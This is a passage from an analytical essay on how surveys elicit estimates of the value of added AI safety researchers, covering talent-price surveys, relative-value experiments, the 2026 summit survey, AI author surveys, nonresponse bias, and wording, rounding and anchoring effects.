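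The prices for existing staff have a similar problem. Leaders who can raise money whenever they need it gain little from more of it, so they will ask for an enormous sum to give up a colleague. The high price then reflects how little another donation is worth to them rather than how much the colleague is worth. 80,000 Hours' *why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much* (2019) lists this among four explanations for the high figures. Another is error, since most respondents seem to have spent only a couple of minutes on the question. A current employee is also worth more than a new one because the organisation has already paid to find and train that person.

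The remaining explanation is that people differ greatly in what they add. Suppose each new employee uses up $100,000 of a manager's time a year. Someone who produces $150,000 then adds a net $50,000, while someone who produces $110,000 adds only $10,000. The first person's output is 36% higher, but their net contribution is five times as large. If this is common, the price of a typical recent hire is a poor guide to the value of the next person an organisation would take on.

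80,000 Hours thought mistakes had probably inflated the figures and advised people not to rely on them for career decisions. It also drafted a replacement question, in which a genie offers either to create an applicant who is as much better than the runner-up as the last hire was, or to give a sum of money to any organisations the respondent names. This version accounts for the runner-up and lets respondents send the money where it would do the most good.

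Later surveys used part of this idea. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey*, run with 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, asked 25 people at a meeting of community leaders to put a price on three losses.

| Mean price of | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring the runner-up instead of the best applicant | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Leaving the role unfilled | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
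| The community not gaining someone with the same lifetime potential | $2,037,500 | $7,308,333 |

The price of a junior person rises 23-fold from the top row to the bottom. Some of the increase comes from counting a whole career instead of one job, and some from no longer subtracting what the runner-up would have done. If a survey about added safety researchers left these points open, people who agreed about everything could give answers that differed by a factor of 23. Even when the three losses were kept separate, answers typically spanned two to three orders of magnitude, and some respondents said the questions were hard to understand.

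The 2017 survey also asked leaders how much more good their organisations would do over three years with twice the pool of suitable applicants. This is close to asking about doubling the number of researchers, although it concerns one organisation's applicants rather than a whole field. The median of 18 answers was 40%, against 28% for twice the funding. The middle 80% of answers ran from 22% to 86%, a factor of four, whereas the same survey's prices for a senior hire ran from $500,000 to $19 million. The narrower spread doesn't show that leaders knew the answer any better, because few people would say that doubling one input more than doubles the output, which leaves less room for the percentages to differ.

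None of the later price surveys repeated the 2018 question about safety researchers in the same form. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) reports the hiring needs of 38 people who run AI safety and related organisations but gives no prices. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* came closest to the 2018 question. It asked blog readers with experience in AI alignment to value various goods in units of one extra technical researcher from a programme like MATS. One good was $1 million for a capable grantmaker, and the 50 usable replies implied a median value of $125,000 per researcher.

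That is a twentieth of the 2018 figure, but it doesn't necessarily mean that researchers had become much less valuable. The 2018 question described someone who could get a job at one of three leading organisations, while this one described a typical graduate of a training programme, and the money would go to a different funder. At $100 million per basis point, $125,000 corresponds to an eighth of a microdoom.

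A commenter who knew MATS's costs said that the survey's rounded price of $100,000 was still four to five times what the programme spends to add one participant. Another reader replied that this did not show MATS should get more money, because the survey had asked about the typical graduate and the last person admitted is usually weaker.

### Comparing one piece of research with another

When a researcher is the unit of value, respondents only have to say how many times as valuable one thing is as another, without using dollars or probabilities. People who disagree about the baseline risk can still agree on that ratio. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Sempere (2022) tested whether people can state such ratios reliably. Six researchers spent an hour or two comparing 15 documents, which ranged from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on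 information theory. They used an app that showed two documents at a time and entered how many times as valuable one was as the other.

Individual participants often gave ratios that contradicted one another. When Sempere multiplied one participant's ratios through the documents in between, one document came out at 2 × 100 × 2 = 400 times the value of another, but the participant had said 33 when comparing the two directly. Another participant, who was taking particular care to be consistent, gave a ratio of 10 by one route and 50,000 by another.

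The participants ranked the documents in fairly similar orders but disagreed about how much more valuable the best were than the worst. One participant put the ratio between the top and bottom documents at about 100,000, and another at about 4 trillion. The range averaged 7.6 orders of magnitude. One participant defended such numbers by arguing that a stub on a wiki might have 1/100,000 as many readers as an influential book, cover a topic 1/1,000 as important, and contain 1/1,000 as many new ideas, which already multiplies to a factor of 100 billion. A reader of the results pointed to an argument that charities in the same field probably differ by less than a factor of five. Multiplying separate factors assumes that they are all real and independent, and small exaggerations in each compound quickly.

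People may be better at ranking than at measuring, so a survey can ask them only which of two things is better. Moss's *A peek at pairwise preference estimation in economics* found that such comparisons are common in health and environmental economics, where a researcher might ask whether someone would rather lose an arm or a leg. A 2026 survey asked AI safety leaders to rate, on a similarly simple scale from less to more, how much of its resources the field should give to different areas. Such answers are easier to give, but a funder can't tell from a ranking whether the better option is worth twice the price. Moss's *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons* (2022) instead kept Sempere's ratios and proposed a statistical model for estimating values from them. Statistical methods can average out random inconsistency, but they can't remove an error that all the participants share.

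Six months later, Sempere turned to AI safety. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere, 2022), six researchers estimated the relative value of nine grants, using both the app and a tree of comparisons. In the tree, they compared each grant with a reference grant, and the reference grants with a year of work by Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher. This time they gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained the answer.

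Five people completed both methods, which produced 45 pairs of ranges, each pair from one person for one grant. In 19 pairs, the two ranges did not overlap. That should happen very rarely when people are 90% sure of each range, so either the ranges were too narrow or the two methods led people to think about different things.

After an hour of discussion the participants estimated again, and their ranges mostly overlapped. Overlap is an easy test to pass when a range is wide. For the first grant, one person's range ran from 0.1 to 1,000, which would overlap with nearly any other answer. Sempere considered the convergence weak evidence of accuracy, since people may agree because they shared what they know or because they gave in to social pressure. He suggested comparing the group's estimates with those made independently by a separate group.

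Even perfectly consistent ratios show only how valuable grants and researchers are relative to each other, not how much they reduce risk. To convert the ratios into risk reductions, Sempere asked some participants how much a year of Christiano's work reduced existential risk. The one answer he displays is 0.03%, which is 300 microdooms if it means an absolute reduction, or 60 if it means a relative reduction from a baseline of 20%. If a new recruit's year were worth a hundredth of Christiano's, it would avert 3 microdooms on the first reading and 0.6 on the second. The same ambiguity, along with any error in the original guess, affects the estimate for every grant and researcher on the scale.

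For important decisions, Sempere recommended modelling step by step how the work affects the risk, instead of using ratios. He tried this for the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. He assumed a 12% chance that someone builds AGI before 2030, a 30% chance that this would happen in Britain, and a 90% chance that DeepMind would then be the builder. He also assumed that the centre would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. Multiplying the three probabilities by the five-point improvement gives about 16 basis points. Sempere reports 8.1, apparently because he also multiplied by the initial 50%. The result depends mostly on the five-point improvement, which he said could reasonably be less than half a point or more than five. Because he wrote down each step, a reader can find the missing factor of two and replace the five points with another guess. A reader could do neither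 if he had only stated that one grant is worth three times another.

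## Choosing whom to ask

Estimating how much added researchers would reduce the risk requires some idea of how likely catastrophe is, what safety research can do about it, and whether companies and governments would act on the results. No group knows all of this well, and each has its own reasons to favor a high or low estimate.

| Group | What they know best | How they may lean |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | What the research consists of and where it is stuck | Joined because they thought it would help, and earn their living from it |
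| Other AI researchers | How people build AI systems, and how often promising research fails | May not know the safety research, and may fear restrictions on their own |
| Forecasters | How often dramatic predictions come true | Learn about the research second-hand |
| Funders | What projects cost, how they turned out, and which applicants just missed out | Have spent money on the field and would like it to have worked |
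| Sceptics | Objections that insiders have stopped noticing | Have a public position to defend |

Safety researchers may give figures that are too high even if they are all honest. Suppose that 1,000 equally well-informed graduates consider joining the field. Half guess that doubling the research would avert 1% of AI catastrophes and half guess 5%, so their average is 3%. If a tenth of the first group and half of the second join, the field gains 50 people who say 1% and 250 who say 5%. Anyone who then surveys these recruits will find an average of 4.3%.

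Financial interests can also bias estimates. A safety researcher's salary depends on funders believing that the danger is large and that research reduces it, so the researcher has a reason to give high estimates of both. An engineer with shares in an AI company has a reason to call the danger small. Colleagues also copy each other's estimates, and if ten people take their figure from the same senior researcher, surveying all ten counts one opinion ten times.

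The opposite selection effect applies to outsiders, because some of them looked into safety research, thought it hopeless and did something else, though many more have never looked into it.

People who volunteer for a survey can still be right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey in which three quarters of participants gave more than a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction. They were more worried than most people, but their median forecasts for tests of AI research ability were largely accurate. However, forecasters can compare their predictions with actual test scores within a year, and they get no such feedback on their estimates of a safety researcher's value.

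### The 2026 summit survey

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk work. In February 2026 the organisers surveyed the people due to attend, and 59 agreed to share their answers publicly.

The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25%, and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. The question didn't restrict the cause to AI, and one respondent was thinking mostly of events such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses, so 25% isn't quite a baseline for AI risk.

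The organisers also asked whether people working on existential risk should direct more or fewer resources to various problems "on the current margin", on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize permanent power, scored highest, with an average of +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents said more or much more. Takeover by misaligned AI, which most alignment research addresses, averaged −0.14. That slight lean towards fewer resources came almost entirely from respondents who expected AGI after 2032, while those who expected it sooner leaned towards more.

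Respondents could then pick up to three sub-fields that they thought most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% of the 58 who answered, or about nine people, picked technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth out of 14. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States ranked highest.

The choices made by the summit's attendees don't show that they thought extra technical researchers would achieve little. Each had only three choices, so someone who valued technical research highly could still have picked three areas that get less money, and one respondent said that their ratings mainly reflected neglect. In memos written for the meeting, attendees also broadly agreed that the field is short of talent rather than funding, so they presumably wanted more people of some kind. One respondent wanted experienced people who could found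 and lead organisations, and thought that most existing fellowships served as internship programmes for AI companies. Someone with that view could give a high figure for an added founder and a low one for an added graduate.

### Kulveit's objections

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected to the organisers' description of the respondents as "leaders and key thinkers". He thought the summit had selected for views common in effective altruism and in two of its hubs, the Constellation office in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. He guessed that this cluster accounts for about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

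He also pointed out that the organisers had given attendees a reading list. Several widely read memos by prominent people argued for prioritising the risk of AI-enabled human takeover, and the survey then found that attendees wanted to prioritise it. In his view, the organisers had invited people who partly agreed already, told them to read the cluster's central figures, polled them, and reported the result as agreement among leaders.

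One of the organisers accepted that an event about existential risk selects for people who take it seriously. They also accepted that the agenda and some popular memos had stressed human takeover, and that some people had answered the survey after reading them. But the organiser thought many had probably answered before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda, though they didn't have full data on this. The organisers chose which memos to highlight at first, but soon ranked them by attendees' votes. Attendees voted heavily for memos on the dangers of aligned AI, while some of the organisers' own picks did less well. The organiser added that the survey came about because people already disagreed over how the field was spending its resources.

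The votes are decent evidence that attendees weren't simply following the reading list, but they don't resolve the complaint about who attended. Another commenter said the organiser had misread that complaint, because several groups outside this cluster care about existential risk. The commenter listed MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study the social and political side of safety, and Anthropic. One attendee thought about two and a half of these five were decently represented.

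Kulveit's last objection was to the wording. Some respondents may have taken "on the current margin" to mean that the total could grow, and voted for more of everything. Others may have assumed a fixed budget, where more for one problem means less for another. If a third of respondents gave misaligned AI takeover a +1 because they wanted the whole field to grow, the other two thirds must have averaged about −0.7, a clear preference for moving money elsewhere. Quite strong opinions about the allocation could therefore average out to −0.14.

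### Asking AI researchers at large

One way to avoid relying on a single cluster of opinion is to ask everyone who publishes on AI. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues came close to this in October 2023 with the survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). They emailed about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues the year before, and 2,778 replied. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI better than humans at every task would turn out extremely badly in the long run, for example through human extinction.

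A random subset of 1,329 respondents also answered a question about whether society should prioritize AI safety research more or less than it does now. Seventy percent said more, compared with 49% in 2016.

This shows wide support for safety research, but an answer of "more" doesn't indicate how much that research would reduce the risk. Respondents could choose it whether they thought doubling the research would avert half of all catastrophes or one in a thousand. The question also covered any research aimed mainly at minimising risks from AI, so a respondent could have been thinking of biased hiring software.

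Another set of questions came closer to the value of added work. Grace and colleagues summarised an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly capable AI system would carry out a request to the letter, even if the result wasn't what people wanted. Of the respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. They may have thought it too hard to make progress on or too early to work on, or they may have thought work on the other problems was also highly valuable.

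Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a larger survey from 2025, in which a team at University College London asked over 4,000 researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" The team concluded that existential threats were not the main worry for most of them. This is compatible with the 5% median, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is far more likely. Neither result shows what another safety researcher would accomplish.

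### Whether outsiders know the research

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested how well AI experts know the ideas that safety researchers work with. He emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at one large machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses.

| Concept | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% |
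| Scalable oversight (supervising AI systems that are more capable than people) | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence (the tendency of AI systems with different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation) | 63% |

Field's abstract reports that 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but that figure is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

Added researchers would do much of their work on scalable oversight. Someone who has never heard of it can still have a sensible view of the baseline risk, but can hardly judge whether doubling that work would help. These respondents weren't hostile to safety work, since 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and only 17% thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

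Field found that people who knew the concepts less well tended to be less concerned, and suggested that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement. The evidence for this is weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of 0.23 with rejecting the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Concern could also lead to knowledge, because people who are already worried have more reason to read the literature. When Field gave respondents a short passage to read, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, their opinions barely changed.

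Safety researchers made up only 9% of the survey's sample, and most came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded Field's work. Their average ratings for all nine statements are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven people gave ratings. Their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 out of 5, compared with 3.27 for academics. If one of the seven had answered 5 instead of 1, their average would have been 2.14. The gap would probably remain, but seven people, mostly from one fellowship, are a poor basis for estimating what safety researchers in general believe.

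### Worry about AI and confidence in research

Someone who is more worried about AI can still expect less benefit from added researchers. A pessimist might put the baseline risk at 90% but think that doubling the research would avert only 0.1% of catastrophes, because companies will race ahead regardless. That doubling would reduce the risk by 0.09 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at only 5% but thinks a doubling would avert a tenth of it expects a reduction of 0.5 points, more than five times as much.

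Many worried people want something other than research, such as a slowdown in AI development. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), executives and researchers at AI companies say they can't safely slow the race on their own, and they urge governments and rivals to impose restraint. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Some of them may think that safety research is useless without a slowdown but very useful with one. Their answer to the doubling question would then depend on whether they expect a slowdown to happen.

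In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, optimistic and pessimistic forecasters agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk by leaving less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to impose protections before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. A respondent who expects such protections might think research matters more, because companies would have to apply it, or less, because the protections would account for most of the reduction in risk.

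Surveys can ask about these beliefs one at a time. In *Expert Survey* (2025), specialists gave 105 areas of AI reliability and security research separate ratings for importance and tractability (how much progress is possible). Estimating the effect of added researchers also requires a rating of whether anyone would use their results.

### People who don't reply

Grace and colleagues got responses from 15% of the people they reached. For every 100 people, about 10 said that society should give safety research more priority, about 5 said that it shouldn't, and 85 didn't respond. The true share wanting more priority could therefore be anywhere from about 10%, if all 85 would have said no, to about 95%, if all would have said yes. Applying the respondents' figure of 70% to the whole group requires assuming that the 85 who didn't respond resemble the 15 who did.

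The people who respond to a survey of AI researchers may not represent the field. One reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a summary of one survey's results, suspected that researchers who aren't worried about AI had not bothered to open the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a critic of the survey and former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

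Another reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* estimated how much uneven response rates could skew its results. About 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. If they were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share would be about 20%. The reader thought such a large difference was implausible because the invitation had mentioned only progress in AI.

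The same arithmetic applies to the 70% who wanted safety research to have more priority. If they were twice as likely to respond as the others, the true share would be 54%, still a majority. If they were three times as likely, it would be 44%.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, by its lead researcher Katja Grace, defends the risk figures well. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about human extinction. Those who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else, and they are unlikely to have taken part out of concern about AI. A tiny informal poll suggested that perhaps 10% of non-respondents had stayed away because of their opinions, though Grace thought that figure was probably too high. Even if all of those people opposed more safety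 research and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the share in favor would fall only from 70% to 64%.

The defence is weaker for questions about the value of research, because respondents may be biased by self-interest as well as alarm. A researcher who works on making AI reliable or fair benefits if society gives such work more priority, even if they have never thought about extinction.

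People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were also underrepresented. This seemed to matter little for forecasts of AI progress. It would matter more in a survey about added safety researchers, because people in industry are the ones who see whether companies use the research.

Small surveys of safety researchers are also imprecise. Of the 58 people who chose sub-fields at the summit, nine chose technical research. If those 58 had been a random sample of a larger group, that result would be compatible with a true share of about 8% to 27%. They weren't a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger.

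### Choosing a sample that others can check

The survey's organisers should publish their sampling frame, the list or rule that determines whom they will invite, before they see any answers. Grace and colleagues did this with the researchers who had published at their six venues. For safety research, the frame could include everyone who has published at certain workshops, worked at certain organisations or applied to certain funders during the past three years. It should include people who have left the field, because they know the research and no longer depend on the field. Publishing the frame stops the organisers from filling gaps with friends and lets readers calculate how many of each kind of person replied.

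The results should then appear separately for each group. In a 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median superforecaster (someone with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) said 2028, the median AI expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. A pooled median would have hidden that superforecasters expected this earlier than experts did, and it would have shifted with the number of people invited from each group. Superforecasters and domain experts differ much more on the probability of extinction.

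A random sample may contain few serious critics, so organisers should also recruit some deliberately. The commenter who listed five other groups that care about existential risk suggested judging the summit by whether its organisers had invited the few people in each group who most strongly opposed the consensus. Hand-picked critics aren't a representative sample, so organisers should leave their estimates out of the average. Their reasons are still useful, particularly if other respondents can read them and revise their own answers.

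Each respondent should also state their employer, their funders, and whether they hold shares in an AI company. In Bensinger's survey, every respondent from MIRI gave a higher answer to the question about research than any respondent from OpenAI. Asking about income won't reveal how much it influences anyone, but a funder would want to know if people who depend on safety grants give figures ten times as high as people who have left the field.

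The organisers have interests too. Open Philanthropy, which also funds safety research, helped pay for the survey by Grace and colleagues. Grace replies that money for such work is easy to find, so there is little reason to please a funder, and that much of the funding went on paying respondents $50 each to reduce bias. That reply is reasonable for a survey about when AI will reach various milestones. But respondents to a survey about what added safety researchers achieve would in effect be judging whether the funder's own grants work, so the funder should have no say in the questions or in who is asked.

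## How wording, answer scales and earlier numbers change the answers

The same people can give very different estimates depending on a survey's wording, its answer scale and the numbers they see first. In one experiment, the typical estimate of the risk of human extinction was lower by a factor of 750,000 in one version of the question than in another. Estimates of how much added researchers would reduce risk are probably at least as sensitive to these changes, because the effects are so small.

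### Odds that nobody has experienced

An effect of 10 microdooms is a chance of 1 in 100,000. An event with that chance of happening each day happens about once in 270 years, so people can't learn from experience what such odds mean. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, says that people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. He recalls Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, saying on a podcast that she was an optimist about AI and that the chance of it causing human extinction was maybe 15% (150,000 microdooms). She apparently meant that the risk was low.

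People also respond weakly to the size of what they are judging, which psychologists call scope insensitivity. For example, *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges et al., 1993) asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

If people judge research the same way, a group asked about 100 extra researchers and a group asked about 1,000 would name similar reductions in risk. The first group's answers would imply about ten times as much risk reduction per added researcher. Organisers can check for this by giving each version of the question to a random half of their sample. If returns are logarithmic and the field has 1,100 people, adding 1,000 should avert about seven times as much risk as adding 100.

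### What rounding does

Respondents tend to round to familiar figures such as 1%, 5% and 10%, and some forms accept only whole percentages. Suppose that 1,100 people work on safety, and a survey asks by how many percentage points doubling the field would lower the risk. The smallest answer above zero is one point, or 10,000 microdooms. That averages about 9 for each of the 1,100 newcomers, but under logarithmic returns the next person to join averts

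10,000 ÷ (1,100 × ln 2) ≈ 13 microdooms.

Someone who believes that the next researcher would avert 4 microdooms should answer 0.3 points, but on this form they have to choose between 0, which implies the researcher has no value, and 1, which is more than three times their actual estimate. At the earlier price of $1 million per microdoom, the two answers differ by $13 million.

The step is smaller if the survey asks for a relative reduction:

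| Answer to the doubling question | Next researcher, if the answer is in percentage points | If it is a share of a 20% baseline | If it is a share of a 2% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 microdooms | 0.26 | 0.026 |
| 1 | 13 microdooms | 2.6 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 26 microdooms | 5.2 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 66 microdooms | 13 | 1.3 |

Letting people type decimals removes the limit, but they still tend to round. Rounding 0.1% up to 1% changes the answer by less than a percentage point but multiplies the estimated value of a researcher by ten. Karger told 80,000 Hours that, for risk estimates, the gap between 0.3% and 3% can similarly matter more in a cost-benefit calculation than the gap between 50% and 60%, because multiplying by a probability ten times larger gives a result ten times larger.

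### The same people, asked for percentages and then odds

The factor of 750,000 comes from a Forecasting Research Institute survey that compared the public with the experts and superforecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk. According to the institute's report, released with *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), 912 college graduates first gave their estimates as percentages. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, both between the medians of the superforecasters (1% and 0.38%) and the experts (6% and 3%).

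In a follow-up survey, the institute showed people from the same sample ten events with known odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then gave their own estimates by filling in X in "1-in-X chance". The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for human extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

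The institute did not randomly assign people to one version or the other. Karger told 80,000 Hours that it recruited them through Prolific, an online platform for survey participants, and later went back to the same people. The follow-up replaced percentages with odds, added the examples, and reached people who had already answered once, so the results can't show how much of the drop each change caused.

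Readers of the announcement disagreed about this. One thought the switch to odds would lower the answers even with few examples, because 1 in 1,000 sounds larger than 0.1%, so someone who wants to say "possible, but extremely unlikely" would need a more extreme number when writing odds. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) lends this some support, reporting that people generally see a risk as smaller when it is given as a percentage than as the equivalent frequency. The paper also warns communicators against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators, which the follow-up required respondents to do.

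Another reader suspected that the rare examples mattered more than the odds format, and suggested an experiment. One group would see rare events described in percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning. The other would see odds, but only for fairly common events, such as a die landing on five or an American dying in a car accident (given as 1 in 100). Tiny answers from the first group would mean the examples were responsible, while tiny answers from the second would mean the format was.

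When the institute tried a shorter list without the rarest examples, several respondents chose the lowest number still on it. Karger said they might be badly calibrated, or might only be trying to say that they thought the risk was very low. If they meant the second, 1 in 30 million stood for "hardly any" and was not an estimate, which may also be true of Khan's 15%.

When Karger gave the interview, the institute had not tried the second version on experts or superforecasters. An institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, expected them to be less affected, because most of the experts had already thought their views through and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely moved either group. Their views do seem firm, though someone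 can firmly believe that AI is dangerous without having a settled estimate of the risk.

A reader pointed out that the effect could be a hundred times smaller among experts and still be very large. If answering in odds lowered experts' median estimate of AI extinction risk by a factor of 10,000, it would fall from 3% to 3 in a million. All safety research combined could then avert at most 3 microdooms of extinction risk, which is less than each added person averts in the earlier worked example.

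Estimates also differ between surveys that both ask for percentages. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes an earlier survey of Americans in which the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. That median is more than seven times the college graduates' 2%. The surveys asked different people as well as different questions, so wording may not explain the gap.

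### The argument over the expert panel

Wording affects experts' answers too. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do every task better than people by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. An occupation might seem to be just a collection of tasks, and the difference surprised Grace and colleagues.

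In 2025 a dispute broke out over the wording in the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a repeated survey of experts and forecasters. One question offered only slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, write short songs as good as a major label's, and book a family holiday.

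In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”*, Yarrow (2025) objected that the slowest scenario was already close to AGI. Anyone who expected less progress had no option that described their view, and the three scenarios might have anchored respondents to fast progress. Yarrow would have preferred a slowest scenario in which progress more or less stops.

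One of the report's authors replied that the question asked which scenario would match reality best, so a person who expected very little progress could choose the slow one. The author added that other questions covered a wider range of outcomes, and that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse. Some people had even complained that AI had already reached the slow scenario. But the author agreed that the report should have used the words "best matching" when presenting the results.

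A grantmaker who had recommended a large grant to the institute found the results themselves reassuring. The slow scenario averaged only 28%, against 23% for the rapid one. If panellists had thought the slow scenario far too ambitious, more of them would presumably have expected it to be the closest match.

Yarrow replied that if the figure had been 95%, people could have said that respondents had seen past the framing. A result can't show that the wording did no harm if any other result would have been read the same way. The only way to find out is to ask at least two versions, so that the survey has a control group. Yarrow is right, but this doesn't settle whether the scenarios actually biased anyone. The report's author said that the panel was running framing tests and would publish them.

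The argument also exposed a clearer mistake in the report, which had presented the average answers as probabilities. The survey had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030. Someone who thinks 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario should answer 30%, whether they are 51% or 99% sure of that figure. One forecaster who had answered the question later also described the figures as probabilities. By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report.

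A doubling question could repeat the first problem if it offered a list such as 1%, 5% and 20%. A respondent whose estimate was 0.01% would have to tick 1%, and readers of the results wouldn't know that the real estimate was lower.

### Anchoring

Even an uninformative earlier number can anchor people's estimates. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number it landed on, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

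The finding has held up well. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) asked more than 6,000 people in 36 samples four anchoring questions from a later study, on subjects such as the height of Mount Everest. All four effects appeared again and were larger than in that study.

Most of those participants were students or internet users guessing at facts they didn't know. Professionals judging something in their own field can be anchored too. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (Northcraft and Neale, 1987), estate agents inspected a house and received information packs that differed only in the asking price. Agents who saw a higher price valued the house more highly, though few listed the asking price among their main considerations. A safety researcher estimating the effect of a colleague has much less information than those agents had.

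A calculator can anchor respondents' estimates. If the box for the doubling figure already contains a number, users need a reason to change it, and many will adjust it only a little. The 2026 career calculator's 7% per doubling could influence its readers this way, as could the 3% that Denkenberger and colleagues used.

Famous risk estimates have the same effect on the baseline. Karger told 80,000 Hours that one expert in the tournament said they had based a forecast on Toby Ord's book. Answers based on the same book are not independent, though relying on it may be sensible, since Ord had thought about the subject for years.

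Answer options also act as anchors, because people assume the organisers chose a reasonable range. In *Response Scales*, Schwarz, Hippler and colleagues (1985) asked Germans how much television they watched each day. When the options ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", 16% reported watching more than two and a half hours. When the lowest option was "up to two and a half hours", 38% did. Answer options may affect estimates of the value of alignment research even more, because people presumably know less about it than about their own television habits.

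People may also avoid the ends of a range. Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2020) had participants bid in an auction against a random opponent and found that stated beliefs could be more concentrated than the true probabilities, even when participants knew those probabilities. If a survey asked how much doubling the number of researchers would reduce the risk, and offered answers from 0% to 50%, a similar tendency would make 20% or 25% look moderate.

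Kulveit's complaint about the memos sent out before the summit survey was mainly about their arguments, but a risk figure in a memo can also anchor respondents' answers. The order of questions can have the same effect. A respondent who has just estimated the baseline risk at 40% may work down from that number when asked for an absolute reduction, and answer 5 or 10 percentage points. Someone asked for the reduction first doesn't have that starting point and might answer 1 point.

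### Odds, logarithmic scales and reference events

Nobody seems to have tested remedies for these problems on questions about added researchers, so the evidence comes from other subjects.

An ordinary scale from 0 to 1 is unsuitable for effects this small. On a line ten centimetres long, one percentage point takes up a millimetre and a microdoom a ten-thousandth of a millimetre. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes medical experts who used a line marked only at 0, 0.5 and 1 to estimate probabilities for cancer of the oesophagus. The experts felt that it gave them very little guidance, and when they put several estimates on the same line, they tended to space them to look neat.

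A logarithmic scale gives each order of magnitude equal space. *The Improbability Scale* proposes scoring a probability *p* as −log₁₀(*p*). A chance of 1 in 100,000 scores 5 and a microdoom scores 6, close to the 5.8 for being dealt a royal flush in five cards. Such a scale cannot show zero or negative effects, so organisers would first have to ask whether more researchers would lower the risk, raise it or leave it unchanged. It also makes tiny answers easier to give, whether or not they are right, and a mark misplaced by one unit changes the estimate tenfold.

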